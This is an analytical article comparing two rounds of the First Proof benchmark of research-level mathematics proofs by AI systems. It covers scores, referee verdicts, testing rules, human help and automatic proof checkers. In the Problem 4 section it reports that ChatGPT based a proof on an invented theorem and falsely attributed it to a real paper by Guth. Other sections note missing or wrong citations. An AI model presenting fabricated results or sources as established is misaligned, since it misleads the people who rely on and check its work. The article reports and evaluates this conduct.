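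Borderline grading also doesn't easily explain ProofCouncil's possible seventh pass. Its best failed answer was to Problem 10, where both referees who recorded a recommendation asked for major revisions. ChatGPT had one closer call on Problem 2, where it credited a result to the wrong paper, but the referees decided not to lower its grade because the reference would be easy to fix.

UCLA's harness and ChatGPT tie at five on the verdicts. ChatGPT is slightly ahead on the finer grades, with two essentially flawless solutions to UCLA's one, though Castelvecchi ranks UCLA's harness second and ChatGPT third.

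The number seven has also been used for the four systems' combined result. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reported that seven of the ten problems got a passing grade from at least one of the four systems, but no single system passed all seven. The seven problems are ProofCouncil's six plus Problem 6.

A rival team's regrading produced noticeably different scores. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose mathematicians to grade the four systems' solutions without knowing which system had written them. They used the same pass threshold as the organisers. The panel passed seven solutions from ProofCouncil, three each from UCLA and ChatGPT, and one from Momus. It also passed eight from RMA, the team's own harness, which uses Claude Opus 4.8.

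The costs that Zhao and colleagues list for the four systems match those of the official run, so the panel seems to have graded the same solutions. If so, because ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions, the panel must have passed at least one of its answers to Problems 4, 8 and 10, all of which the official referees failed. The panel must also have failed at least two solutions from UCLA's harness and at least two from ChatGPT that the official referees passed. Expert graders can evidently differ by a problem or two per system. There is more reason to use the official verdicts as the standard, because the referee reports are public and the organisers had no system of their own in the comparison.

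### Problem 5: a correct and novel proof

The strongest result of the batch was ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, by Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti. It concerns the equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + \delta_0(u) + \dot{W}.$$

$u(x,t)$ can represent the height of a string at position $x$ and time $t$, with both ends fixed at height zero. The second-derivative term smooths out kinks. The random noise $\dot{W}$ jolts every point independently at every moment. The remaining term, $\delta_0(u)$, pushes the string upwards with infinite strength, but only where its height is exactly zero.

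An invariant measure is a statistical equilibrium. If one picks the starting shape at random from it, the shape at any later time has the same distribution. The problem is whether this equation can have more than one invariant measure, and the answer is no.

Mathematicians have several classical methods for proving that an equilibrium is unique, but they don't apply directly here because the infinitely concentrated push is too irregular. One of these methods uses the strong Feller property, which means roughly that the noise quickly blurs the exact starting shape. In a 2011 paper, Zambotti and a co-author remarked that proving this property for such an equation seemed out of reach. The three contributors' new proof uses a weaker version of the property that concerns only the long run.

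ProofCouncil took another route:

1. It bounded the accumulated effect of the push. For this it used the stochastic sewing lemma, a tool due to Khoa Lê that splits a stretch of time into short pieces, estimates each piece and controls the error in joining them. The push is wild at any single moment, but the noise keeps moving the string, so the total over time is much tamer.
2. With that bound, it could treat the push as a small disturbance of the simpler equation without the push, whose equilibrium is a well-understood Gaussian distribution. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about how adding a push changes the probabilities of a random process, then became usable.
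3. It deduced that, from any starting shape, an event that has probability zero in the Gaussian equilibrium also has probability zero for the full equation after a finite time.
4. A classical argument in ergodic theory, the study of long-run behaviour, then gave uniqueness.

The contributors also used the sewing lemma, but differently. The finite-time statement in step 3 is somewhat stronger than the corresponding step in their proof. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, and their complaints were about presentation. For example, they wanted a sentence explaining why the bound in step 1 matters before the solution proves it.

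ChatGPT's failed attempt called a version of the statement in step 3 the "key point" but did not prove it. It cited a theorem that it said covered every starting shape, but the theorem covers only almost every one, and the difficulty lies in the exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble spotting the mistake. UCLA's harness listed conditions that would imply uniqueness but acknowledged that it had not shown that any of them hold for this equation.

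ProofCouncil had help from models other than its base model on this problem. Its copy of ChatGPT contributed ideas, Claude made useful comments, and Gemini supported the chosen approach.

### Problem 3: a partial answer that passed

Problem 3 is the coin problem of Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov. The task is to find the values of $p$ for which, whatever the coins' weights, the total weight of the coins that land heads is at least its average value, $p$, with probability at least $p$. ProofCouncil solved the problem for some values of $p$ and left others open.

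Its main tool was a colouring argument, which is easiest to follow for $p = 1/k$. Each weight gets one of $k$ colours at random, and red counts as heads, so each weight is heads with probability $1/k$. The weights add up to 1, so at least one colour has a total weight of $1/k$ or more. The colours are interchangeable, so red has that much weight with probability at least $1/k$, which is the inequality.

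For $p = 2/k$, both red and blue count as heads. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of colours, and the inequality follows if there are always at least $k-1$ pairs with a combined weight of $2/k$ or more. Subtracting $1/k from each colour's weight gives $k$ numbers that add up to zero, and the condition becomes that at least $k-1$ pairs of these numbers have a sum of zero or more. This is true when $k$ is at least 6.

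The old conjecture that ProofCouncil missed makes the same kind of claim about larger groups. The mathematicians Manickam, Miklós and Singhi conjectured that if $n$ numbers have a sum of zero or more, then at least

$$\binom{n-1}{j-1}$$

of the groups of $j$ numbers do too, provided that $n \ge 4j$. That is a fraction $j/n$ of all such groups, so the colouring argument would give the inequality for $p = j/n$. ProofCouncil had therefore been working with a case of the conjecture without recognising it. If it had made the connection, it could have found a theorem of Alexey Pokrovskiy that proves a weak form of the conjecture and gives the inequality for every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, as in the contributors' proof.

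ProofCouncil also proved that the inequality can fail for every $p$ between 1/3 and 1, except 1/2. For example, it fails for three equal weights when $p = 0.4$. The heads weigh at least 0.4 only if two or more of the three coins land heads, which has probability 0.352.

ProofCouncil's answer leaves gaps below 1/3, such as $p = 3/10$. Milojević and Sudakov's answer is also incomplete. It covers every very small $p$, while ProofCouncil's covers a sequence of separate values, some much larger, such as 1/4 and 2/7. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

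The proof passed only because the referees did not insist on the link to the conjecture, which Milojević and Sudakov regard as the main novelty of their own argument. If the referees had insisted on it, ProofCouncil would have scored five, the same as ChatGPT. ProofCouncil's own critic was stricter and rejected the proof in every round.

ChatGPT and UCLA's harness each tried to solve this problem for the whole range up to 1/3 and failed. Each relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the works it cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. One of ChatGPT's, with a slight change, would be a form of another open conjecture. Momus proved the case $p = 1/k$ and conjectured that no other positive $p$ works, but ProofCouncil's result for $p = 2/7$ refutes this.

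### Problem 4: a theorem that does not exist

Larry Guth's Problem 4 is about maps from one four-dimensional box, $R$, to another, $S$. The boxes have side lengths $R_1 \le R_2 \le R_3 \le R_4$ and $S_1 \le S_2 \le S_3 \le S_4$. Each map takes the boundary of $R$ to the boundary of $S$ and covers $S$ exactly once, counting with signs. It may stretch lengths but may not increase the area of any two-dimensional surface.

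Such a map cannot increase four-dimensional volume either, so $R$ must have at least the volume of $S$. Guth asks for more when the shortest side of $R$ is much shorter than the shortest side of $S$. Up to a constant factor, either $R_3R_4$ must be at least $S_3S_4$, or the volume of $R$ must be at least

$$S_1 S_2^{1/2} S_3^{3/2} S_4.$$

This is $\sqrt{S_3/S_2}$ times the volume of $S$. For a box $S$ with sides 1, 1, 100 and 100, the factor is ten.

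ChatGPT's proof relies on an invented "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially equivalent to the problem. It attributes the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's paper *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*. The paper is real but contains no such statement. The result follows from the invented theorem in a few trivial steps. All three referees caught the invention. The citation makes it more plausible, since a reader would expect to find such a theorem in a closely related paper by the same mathematician.

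ProofCouncil, which used the same base model, made some progress beyond the published literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. One referee recognised some ideas from Guth's own solution in its answer, but not the most novel one, which is to cut a flat rectangle out of $S$ and use the extra topology of what remains to constrain the map. ProofCouncil instead reduced the problem to a complicated inequality and gave no reason to believe that the inequality holds. Partial progress was not enough for a pass because Problem 4, unlike Problem 3, asks for a proof of one specific statement.

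The other two attempts were weaker. UCLA's harness proved a different theorem that follows from standard facts. The first page of Momus's attempt contains two false inequalities. Doubling every edge length of both boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither can hold for boxes of all sizes.

Johannes Schmitt, who led the ProofCouncil team, told Castelvecchi that on some of the unsolved problems the systems lacked one more unexpected idea, while on others they had the right overall approach but could not work out the details. Problem 4 fits the first description and Problem 10 the second. ChatGPT had a coherent strategy for Problem 10, but it cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it, and the referees thought the proof needed a lot more argument.

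Problem 8 concerns matroids, an abstract version of linear independence, and asks whether a certain order-reversing symmetry extends to a larger collection of objects. UCLA's harness came closest, with useful ideas but major gaps in two lemmas. ProofCouncil cited two sources for its crucial step, but one covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a long time on the missing step and believe it is probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

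After the results came out, the ProofCouncil team tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could detect that gap. Given only the proof, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions, which would have been a pass. It changed its recommendation to major revisions after seeing the human solution. It agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved only after it had also read the referees' reports.

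## Three ways to read the two results

The February and June scores can support three conclusions. AI may have become much better at proving research-level lemmas in four months, the best systems may have barely improved, or the two tests may have been too different to compare. The conclusion depends largely on which pair of scores one compares.

| What one compares | First batch | Second batch |
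|---|---|---|
| Best result from public models without an outside harness | 2 | 5 |
| Best single system of any kind | 6 | 6, or 7 without the server errors |
| Problems solved by at least one system | 8, if every company claim holds | 7 |

Most published reactions judge one batch at a time, and they have judged similar scores very differently. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) counted over half of the February problems as solved and said this was arguably when the models "finished graduate school". In June, the best system solved six or seven of ten problems, and Scientific American gave AI a "C–", roughly the grade for 70% in an American school.

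### Fast progress in public models

In the organisers' own tests, public models solved two problems in February and five in June, just under four months later. These totals understate the change in one respect, because the February total counted the best of several answers from two companies' models, while all five June solutions came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and one retry.

A mathematician could also buy these abilities. According to Moskowitz, ChatGPT's attempts at all ten June problems cost \$117. ProofCouncil's cost \$3,186. Abouzaid told Scientific American that he worries about a future in which grant proposals contain big budget lines for tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

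The figures can be read as a rise from two to five, but no prominent commentator seems to have based an argument on that reading. Scientific American came close when it wrote in June that "peak performance continues to improve", but that describes the best systems of any kind. First Proof's organisers made the equivalent claim about the following four months when they announced in October that "frontier systems improved". They based this on ProofCouncil and OpenAI's public model each solving two more problems than in the previous batch, for totals of nine and seven respectively. An increase of two implies a June total of seven for ProofCouncil, so the organisers were evidently including the problem it lost to server errors.

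Several mathematicians thought AI was improving fast before they had seen the June results. Daniel Litt wrote in a February essay, which Quanta Magazine quotes, that "it's very likely that this technology is bigger than the computer." The public models' score of two can't have impressed him, since it was at the bottom of the range he had expected, but he thought capabilities were clearly improving very quickly. He also criticized the "enormous amount of garbage" that surrounded the first batch's correct solutions, in a passage from the same essay that Panidapu quotes in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University told Howlett in February that he had heard from colleagues who were "in shock".

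Anna Gilbert came closer to making a prediction. Her candidate problem for the second batch mixed probability with graph theory, and at the spring workshop the public models struggled with one step of the proof. OpenAI then announced a run of results in combinatorics. On the day of the June announcement, Gilbert wrote that she now expected this step to be easy for models to solve too. The organisers had put her problem in a separate set for the public to try, so the June verdicts don't show whether she was right.

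The AI solutions may also have used more modern mathematics in June than in February. On the day the February answers came out, Abouzaid told Howlett that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". In June, ProofCouncil settled a question about random differential equations with recent probabilistic tools, and impressed the referees. But that is one proof, and Abouzaid spoke before experts had finished judging Aletheia's answers, one of which used a deep theorem of Kasparov.

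### Little change at the top

After the companies' announcements in February, one system was already credited with six problems out of ten. The best result in June was six or seven. The number of problems solved by at least one system fell from eight to seven.

The February total of eight is open to question because it includes two problems that only OpenAI's internal model solved, with help from OpenAI's staff. According to the introduction to Tamara Kolda's essay, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, such help was strictly against First Proof's rules. Without those two problems the total is six, which may be why Panidapu gives a range of six to eight and Moskowitz writes "at least six". The case for a plateau still holds, since Aletheia's six solutions did not depend on anyone at OpenAI.

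The systems' faults also look similar across the two batches. Kolda wrote in February that an AI system seemed more likely to solve a problem when the general approach was common in the literature. She called its inability to give reliable sources "a killer". In June, Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results. Lauren Williams told Castelvecchi that she was surprised by an "egregious" lack of citations.

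Nobody quoted in the coverage argues outright that the best performance stayed the same, so this too is a reading that the figures allow. The June press leaned towards disappointment, though. Under its "C–" headline, Scientific American described language models as useful but deeply flawed assistants that produce large amounts of garbage along with the good proofs. Castelvecchi reported in *Nature* that the AI systems had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians.

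That comparison with humans is less informative than it sounds, because the organisers chose only problems that mathematicians had already solved, so humans could not have scored less than ten. The contributors also worked in their own specialities and took as long as they needed. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the research behind Problem 6, which UCLA's harness solved within its 24-hour run. No mathematician attempted all ten problems under the same conditions, and one who did would probably have struggled with most of the fields.

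A bigger problem for the plateau reading is that no internal system took part in June. Moskowitz reports that the organisers turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models. Aletheia's six therefore reflects what a company had privately in February, while ProofCouncil's six reflects what an academic team could build from public models by the end of May. Equal scores would mean that the public had caught up in four months, but they would not show how capable the companies' own systems were by then.

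Kevin Barreto of Cambridge, who runs his own informal mathematical tests of AI, had been "somewhat disappointed" by the February results. After June he told Castelvecchi that he would have enjoyed seeing the three big labs' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is". The frontier had probably moved, since Castelvecchi notes that in May an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem of Paul Erdős. If there was a plateau, it was short, because at least one system solved each of the ten problems in October.

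### No valid comparison

The organisers never offered the first batch as a measurement. "We are thinking of this as an experiment," Abouzaid told Howlett in February. "Our goal was to get feedback." In their June report, Abouzaid and colleagues call the first batch an "informal collaborative experiment" and the second a more formal benchmark. Their table comparing the two lists autonomy as "not verified" for the February systems and "near-guaranteed" for the June systems. Williams likewise told Scientific American that the second batch was much closer to a proper benchmark.

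Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon, who heads an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, told Castelvecchi that the organisers had made the second batch "more controlled and systematic". Anthropic (2026) called First Proof the kind of evaluation the field needs, but added that how the systems solved the February problems matters a lot. Williams had raised the same difficulty with Howlett in February, asking how anyone could separate the human and AI contributions to an answer once people had taken part.

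Even the organisers' February test of public models has no exact counterpart in June. Abouzaid and colleagues list it in their table as preliminary testing and pair it with the April trials of candidate problems. Public models solved two problems in the February test and, in the April trials, none of the ten that made it into the second batch. This is not a fair measure of decline, because the April trials had a 30-minute limit and did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The apparent trend depends heavily on which tests are compared.

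Chance could also explain much of the results. If public models had not improved at all and the two batches were equally hard, the seven successes, two from February and five from June, would be scattered at random over the twenty problems. At least five of them would then land in the second batch about 17% of the time, so an apparent jump from two to five is not very surprising even without progress. The small numbers are also weak evidence of a plateau, since a system could improve quite a lot and still score six twice.

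*From Solvers to Research*, a survey that first appeared in July 2026 and was revised in November, advises against pooling the second and third First Proof batches into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring rubric changed. Nine of the survey's authors built or led the UCLA harness that competed in June, a conflict of interest that they disclose, but the advice is sensible regardless. It applies even more strongly to the first two batches, because more changed between February and June than between June and October, including who ran most of the systems.

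Still, the two scores can be compared if the tests are similar enough, whereas adding them together to get, say, 12 out of 20 treats the batches as one test. The organisers compared June with October, despite new problems and a new rubric. They had run both tests, and successive versions of the same systems had entered.

By that standard, the objection is strongest against the companies' February scores, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran their own systems and collected their own expert opinions. It is weaker against the two problems that public models solved, because the organisers ran those tests themselves, without human help, using an earlier version of the ChatGPT model they tested in June. Comparing two with five is rough but not meaningless.

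### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about how people measured the scores. If June's referees would have failed one of Aletheia's six solutions, perhaps the disputed proof of Problem 8, then the top score rose by more than it seems. If they would have passed the public models' nearly complete answer to February's Problem 5, then the public models improved by less than it seems.

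The difficulty of the problems could change either conclusion. Six out of ten is a better result on a harder batch, and a rise from two to five could come entirely from easier problems. Difficulty is hard to judge even within a batch. Williams told Castelvecchi it was unclear whether the June problems that no system solved were harder than the others.

People also disagree about which systems to match. A mathematician deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT will want to compare public models with public models. Someone trying to find the limits of the technology needs scores for internal systems from both batches, but there is no score for an internal system in June. ProofCouncil is hard to place because it is built from public models but works more like Aletheia, with one part writing proofs and another checking them.

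Finally, counting solved problems weights very different achievements equally. In June, ProofCouncil got one point for adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof to Problem 2 and one for its new argument on Problem 5. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ greatly in how useful they would be to someone whose problem is unlike anything already published.

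## Were the two scores measured the same way?

No, and most of the differences favoured the companies' systems in February. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had over a week, could try each problem as often as they liked, and chose experts to judge their own proofs. The June systems had a day and one answer per problem, and the organisers recruited the referees.

| | Company systems, first batch | All four systems, second batch |
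|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Anyone, with any system | Systems built on public models, selected by the organisers |
| Who ran the systems | The companies | The organisers |
| Time | Just over a week | 24 hours for all ten problems |
| Answers per problem | No limit | One |
| Evidence that nobody helped | The companies' own accounts | Logs and code, which the organisers published |
| Who judged the proofs | Experts the companies consulted, and mathematicians online | Two or three referees, who did not know which system wrote each proof |

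The organisers' February test of public models partly fits both columns, because they ran it themselves but only the contributor of each problem judged the answers.

The first batch had a written standard, which Feng and colleagues quote from First Proof's website. An AI system had to produce its proof autonomously, without relying on people for any mathematical idea or for help isolating the core of the problem. Citations had to include precise statement numbers and point to peer-reviewed articles or preprints. In their February paper, Abouzaid and colleagues also asked that participants ideally share complete transcripts, but nobody enforced the standard or this request.

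### Time and repeated attempts

In June the organisers ran each entrant's code in an isolated container. The code could call AI models and fetch papers, but only the organisers' operator could connect to the machine. When the code finished or 24 hours had passed, the organisers collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down. Entrants could write general advice into the code beforehand, but had no practical way to give it hints about a particular problem.

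The time limit affected the harnesses. UCLA's ran for 23.1 hours and ProofCouncil for 22.9, while Momus finished in 7.8. During practice, ProofCouncil's team had raised the harness's maximum number of rounds from 10 to 200 so that it would keep working until time ran out.

With a week, ProofCouncil would almost certainly have returned an answer to Problem 6, because its team could have waited for OpenAI's servers to recover. It is less clear that extra time would have helped with the problems it failed. *ProofCouncil* reports that during practice runs, the harness often got stuck patching one flaw in a proof without getting closer to a complete solution.

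OpenAI gained more from the long February window because its model was still in training. If OpenAI had been required to enter a single version of the model on the first weekend, it might have scored two, the same as the public models.

Repeated attempts help even if the model stays the same. Suppose a system solves a problem with probability $q$ on each try, and somebody can recognise a correct proof. With $k$ independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

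$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

OpenAI presented the best of "a few attempts" for some problems, but did not say which problems or how many attempts. If a system solves a problem 30% of the time, three tries would raise its chance of solving it to 66%.

Feng and colleagues at DeepMind also concluded that the February rules didn't seem to forbid using human expertise to pick the best of several answers, although doing so offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with the AI's ability. They limited themselves to two versions of Aletheia per problem. They had also started a third version, which they made use more computation, but stopped it after it had answered Problems 2 and 9. To stay within two attempts, they delayed Aletheia B's runs on those problems until the evening of the deadline and did not read the output until later.

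Aletheia A solved four problems and Aletheia B solved five. Taking the better answer to each problem raised the total to six. With a single entry, as in June, Aletheia would have scored four or five, below ProofCouncil's six.

### Human help in OpenAI's run

OpenAI's staff suggested strategies for the model to retry and, after hearing from experts, asked it for clarifications. OpenAI says the clarifications were meant to make the reasoning easier to verify. That may be true of some of them, but a request to explain a step also shows the model where an expert sees a weakness.

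DeepMind's team considered allowing the same kind of exchange but decided against it. They thought the result could still count as autonomous if they published the whole transcript and observers agreed that the human messages contained no mathematical ideas. But on problems this hard, it takes an expert to know which step to ask about.

June's results suggest how much such help could raise a score. In the three solutions that got major revisions, including ProofCouncil's to Problem 10, the referees saw some promise in the approach and identified what was missing. If somebody had returned those comments to the systems and given them several more days, one or two of the solutions might have passed. ProofCouncil could therefore plausibly have scored eight under OpenAI's February conditions, by adding Problems 6 and 10.

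The score OpenAI's model would have earned without help is harder to estimate. It would probably have solved Problems 9 and 10, since public models solved them too. Aletheia solved Problem 5 unaided, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's model could have. Problems 4 and 6 are the most doubtful, because no other system in the comparison solved them and the prompt for Problem 6 named the method to try. OpenAI's unaided score could be anything from two to five.

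OpenAI has been fairly open about this. It added an appendix to its proofs with prompt patterns and examples that "aim to simulate" the staff's exchanges with the model. These can illustrate the kind of help the staff gave, but readers cannot use them to check where a particular idea came from. OpenAI also said it looked forward to discussing a more rigorous experiment with the organisers, and in June its public model took part under their control.

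DeepMind disclosed more. Its paper includes a "Human-AI Interaction Card" that lists all human input, and the raw prompts and outputs are public. Abouzaid confirmed in an online discussion that the organisers had received the solutions before the deadline. The team mislabelled one file, so the email left out Aletheia A's answer to Problem 10, but Aletheia B had also solved that problem.

### Who judged the proofs

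DeepMind's stated threshold was close to June's, since both allowed minor revisions. But the companies had much more freedom in how they reached a verdict. DeepMind's team relied partly on colleagues and kept revising the verdicts after the deadline. For instance, the team first recorded Aletheia A's correct proof for Problem 10 as incorrect because an expert's message about it had reached the project's lead author in garbled form.

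June's referees met at Harvard for two days. They could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics but had to reach their own judgments. The problem contributors had suggested names, so the referees were not complete outsiders. At least one contributor seems to have refereed his own problem. Richard Schwartz set Problem 2, and a referee of UCLA's solution complained that it cited other papers on the subject but not Schwartz's, writing that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not".

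The February proof most likely to be judged differently under June's system is Aletheia's solution to Problem 8, which five of seven experts called correct. If the organisers had picked three of those seven at random, at least two would have called the proof correct in 30 of the 35 possible panels, and all three in only ten. June's editors considered more than the vote count, and would also have asked whether the referees needed to see the missing detail about joining the smoothed corners. The proof would probably have passed, leaving Aletheia's score at six. Otherwise, the score would have been five.

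February's written standard for citations was stricter than June's. Feng and colleagues admit that many of Aletheia's answers lack the precise references First Proof had asked for, but argue that they still meet the standards of the published literature. In June, a correct and comprehensible proof could not fail because of its citations. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees flagged missing or wrong references in four of ProofCouncil's six passing solutions and four of ChatGPT's five. Applying the February wording literally could leave ProofCouncil with two solved problems and ChatGPT with one. Those counts would be a poor measure of mathematical ability, but they show how much the June scores depend on judging correctness separately from citations.

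### Regrading by people and by machines

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of how reliable June's verdicts were. The researchers used the second batch's solutions and referee reports to test an automatic proof checker. Abouzaid is one of them, so the study is not fully independent. They excluded one system whose proofs had a large number of errors, presumably Momus, and kept only the solutions on which all the referees agreed. This left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones.

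ProofCouncil, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT had exactly 13 failing solutions between them, so it appears that every referee of each one thought it should fail. The referees hesitated between major revisions and rejection in a few cases, such as ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 8, but this did not affect the score.

Agreement among referees who spent two days together is weaker evidence than agreement between separate panels. If Zhao and colleagues' panel graded the same solutions, it must have reversed at least five of the 39 official verdicts. Disagreement on that scale could easily account for the one-problem difference between February's best system and June's.

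Automatic grading would avoid the cost of assembling a panel, but so far it is less reliable. Barkallah and colleagues have a language model rewrite a proof as a set of small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks the modules separately, which makes it harder for a mistake to hide in a long text. They compared the results with 24 errors that the June referees had found:

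| Method, using GPT-5.5 | Share of the referees' errors found | Share of objections that matched a referee's |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole proof once | 54% | 76% |
| Checking it module by module once | 66% | 77% |

Repeating the module checks raised the share of errors that the checker found, but only to 71%. The team blocked the First Proof website and GitHub, where the referee reports are public, and audited the sites that the models visited. The test was easier than real refereeing in one respect, because it excluded solutions that any referee had graded as needing minor revisions. It therefore provides little evidence of whether the checker can tell minor from major revisions, the distinction that decides whether a solution passes.

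Sun ran a similar test on 21 proofs from the first batch. Ten were flawed: eight answers from the organisers' test of public models, Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7, and OpenAI's withdrawn answer to Problem 2. The other eleven were the Aletheia and OpenAI proofs that Sun took to be correct. A checker succeeded if it reached the right verdict and, when the proof was flawed, pointed to a step that was actually wrong.

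GPT-5.4 judged about 16 of the 21 proofs correctly when given each one whole. It repeatedly accepted Aletheia A's false proof of Problem 7. Sun's step-by-step checker got 18 right. It rejected all ten flawed proofs, but also three of the eleven correct ones. A simpler method that went through each proof one sentence at a time also got 18 right. It accepted one flawed proof and rejected two correct ones.

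When asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly. This was the best result in the study, but Sun trusts it least. The first batch's solutions and the online arguments about them had been public for months by then, and Sun suspects that Gemini's developers had trained it on some of that material. If so, the model could recognise a correct approach without checking the details. The same concern applies to any attempt to regrade old First Proof answers with a newer model.

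### February's answers under June's rules

June's entry rules would have excluded OpenAI's model and both versions of Aletheia. Aletheia A comes closest to qualifying, because it used the same base model as the public Gemini 3 Deep Think. If Google had released the agent's code and the organisers had been able to run it on the public model, Aletheia A might have entered and scored four.

The organisers did not grade the answers from the public models they tested in one shot, but the contributors' comments in the February paper are detailed enough to compare with June's definitions. The verdicts in this table are rough estimates that no referee has confirmed.

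| Problem | The contributor's view of the best answer | Estimated June verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Essentially correct, though "somewhat fidgety" in places | Minor revisions |
| 10 | Correct and faster than her own, but missing citations | Minor revisions |
| 5 | Right theorem, with some details sketched or garbled | Borderline |
| 8 | Right start, with errors that need significant computation to repair | Major revisions |
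| 2 | Right first half, then an unworkable plan for the key step | Reject, or possibly major revisions |
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | False, trivial, very vague or incomplete | Reject |

Problem 5 is the hardest to judge. ChatGPT's answer left some assumptions out of its later statements and used the term "geometric objects" without defining it. The definition is in the published paper whose outline the proof follows, so a specialist could look it up. If a referee trusted a specialist to restore the missing assumptions too, the answer would pass. Gemini's answer was weaker because one direction of its argument was more of a sketch than a proof.

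Problem 8 fits the definition of major revisions quite well. The model's strategy could work, but its local changes near the corners interfered with each other or with the edges. Abouzaid designed his own proof to avoid most of the computation that a repair would need, so a referee would surely want to see the repaired version.

The public models' February score therefore becomes two or three. It could also fall to one, because each system got only one answer per problem in June, while the February count takes the best answer from two models and two prompts. Some of those answers to Problem 9 were wrong. Even three is below ChatGPT's five in June, or the four it would presumably have scored without its retry. The public models still improved after accounting for the change of rules, though the gain might be as small as one problem.

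### June's answers under February's rules

February's rules let anyone try anything, so it is natural to compare how many problems at least one system solved in each batch. OpenAI's model and Aletheia together claimed to have solved eight problems in February, and the four June systems together passed seven.

A combined total depends on how many systems take part and how different they are. The February total combines results from two companies' internal systems, which overlapped on only three problems. Three of June's four systems ran on the same model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the fourth had a corrupted run. Combining the June results added only one problem to ProofCouncil's score, which ProofCouncil had missed because of server errors. Because the June systems were so similar, their total of seven is not clearly a worse result than February's eight.

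The February round was also open to people outside the big companies. If Armstrong and colleagues' claimed solution to Problem 3 is correct, the first batch's total rises to nine, with only Martin Hairer's Problem 1 unsolved by AI.

Scoring the second batch as loosely as the first would mean counting attempts that other teams made after the organisers had published it. Zhao and colleagues' panel passed eight solutions from their own harness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports ten out of ten for a harness called Ansatz, counting nine full solutions and a partial answer to the coin problem. The official referees had also accepted a partial answer to that problem from ProofCouncil. The paper also lists scores of four, six and seven for three other set-ups.

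The Ansatz team switched off web search and withheld the published answers while the system worked on the problems, so it couldn't look up a solution, although a model trained after 10 June could still have learned one. AI models graded the work by comparing the system's conclusions with the published answers and summaries of the referee reports. A proof can reach the right conclusion through a false step, and the automatic checkers tested on both batches made mistakes even when they examined the arguments in detail. A score of ten out of ten under those conditions is therefore weaker evidence than the seven problems that the June referees passed.

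## Did the problems get harder?

The June problems were probably harder than February's for the AI systems of early 2026, mainly because of how the organisers chose them. In April the contributors tried their candidate problems on several public models, and none solved any of the ten on the final list. There is much less evidence that the June problems were harder for mathematicians.

### How the organisers chose each batch

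For the first batch, the organisers tried about 20 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and, once it came out, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. In their February paper, Abouzaid and colleagues list four conditions for the final ten. The models must not have found an existing answer that the contributor had missed. They had to be able to restate the question correctly from a one-page statement. The contributor had to agree to release a short proof on time, and no organiser could supply more than one problem.

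These conditions allowed problems that a model could solve. The organisers tried more than ten questions to find the boundary between what the models could and could not do, and the final list had problems on both sides of it. Public models solved Problems 9 and 10 one or two days before the release.

Abouzaid and colleagues gave contributors to the second batch stricter instructions, asking for problems that take a "nonstandard insight" to answer. They also allowed proofs of up to eight pages instead of about five. Between 23 and 30 April, the contributors tested their candidate problems on ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5 at high and extra-high settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers wanted to be confident that a model could understand each problem, that no standard approach would solve it, and that the answer did not follow from a closely related published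 proof.

Gilbert, who took part, writes that contributors called a problem "broken" if a model could solve it or came close. They also reworded their questions to get the best answers they could from the models. If ChatGPT 5.5 at its extra-high setting was about as good at mathematics as February's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, the drop from two solved problems to none suggests that the second batch was harder.

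### What screening does to a score

Screening can lower a model's score even if the model and the supply of problems stay the same. Suppose contributors offer 20 candidate problems. An older model can solve 8 of them, and a newer one can solve the same 8 and 5 more. If the organisers remove the 8 that the older model solves, the newer model solves 5 of the remaining 12 and scores 42%. Without screening, it would have solved 13 of the 20 and scored 65%.

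Now suppose an earlier batch was just as hard but had no screening. The older model would have scored about 40% on it. Anyone comparing the published scores of 40% and then 42% might conclude that progress had stopped, although the newer model solves 13 of the original 20 problems and the older one only 8.

Applying the June rule to the February problems would remove Problems 9 and 10, which public models solved, and leave eight. Aletheia solved four of those (50%) and OpenAI's internal model solved three (38%). ProofCouncil's 60% in June would then look like an improvement, even with one problem lost to server errors. The public models would have scored zero out of eight, but that score is meaningless because the rule removes the problems they solved.

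### How much the screening removed

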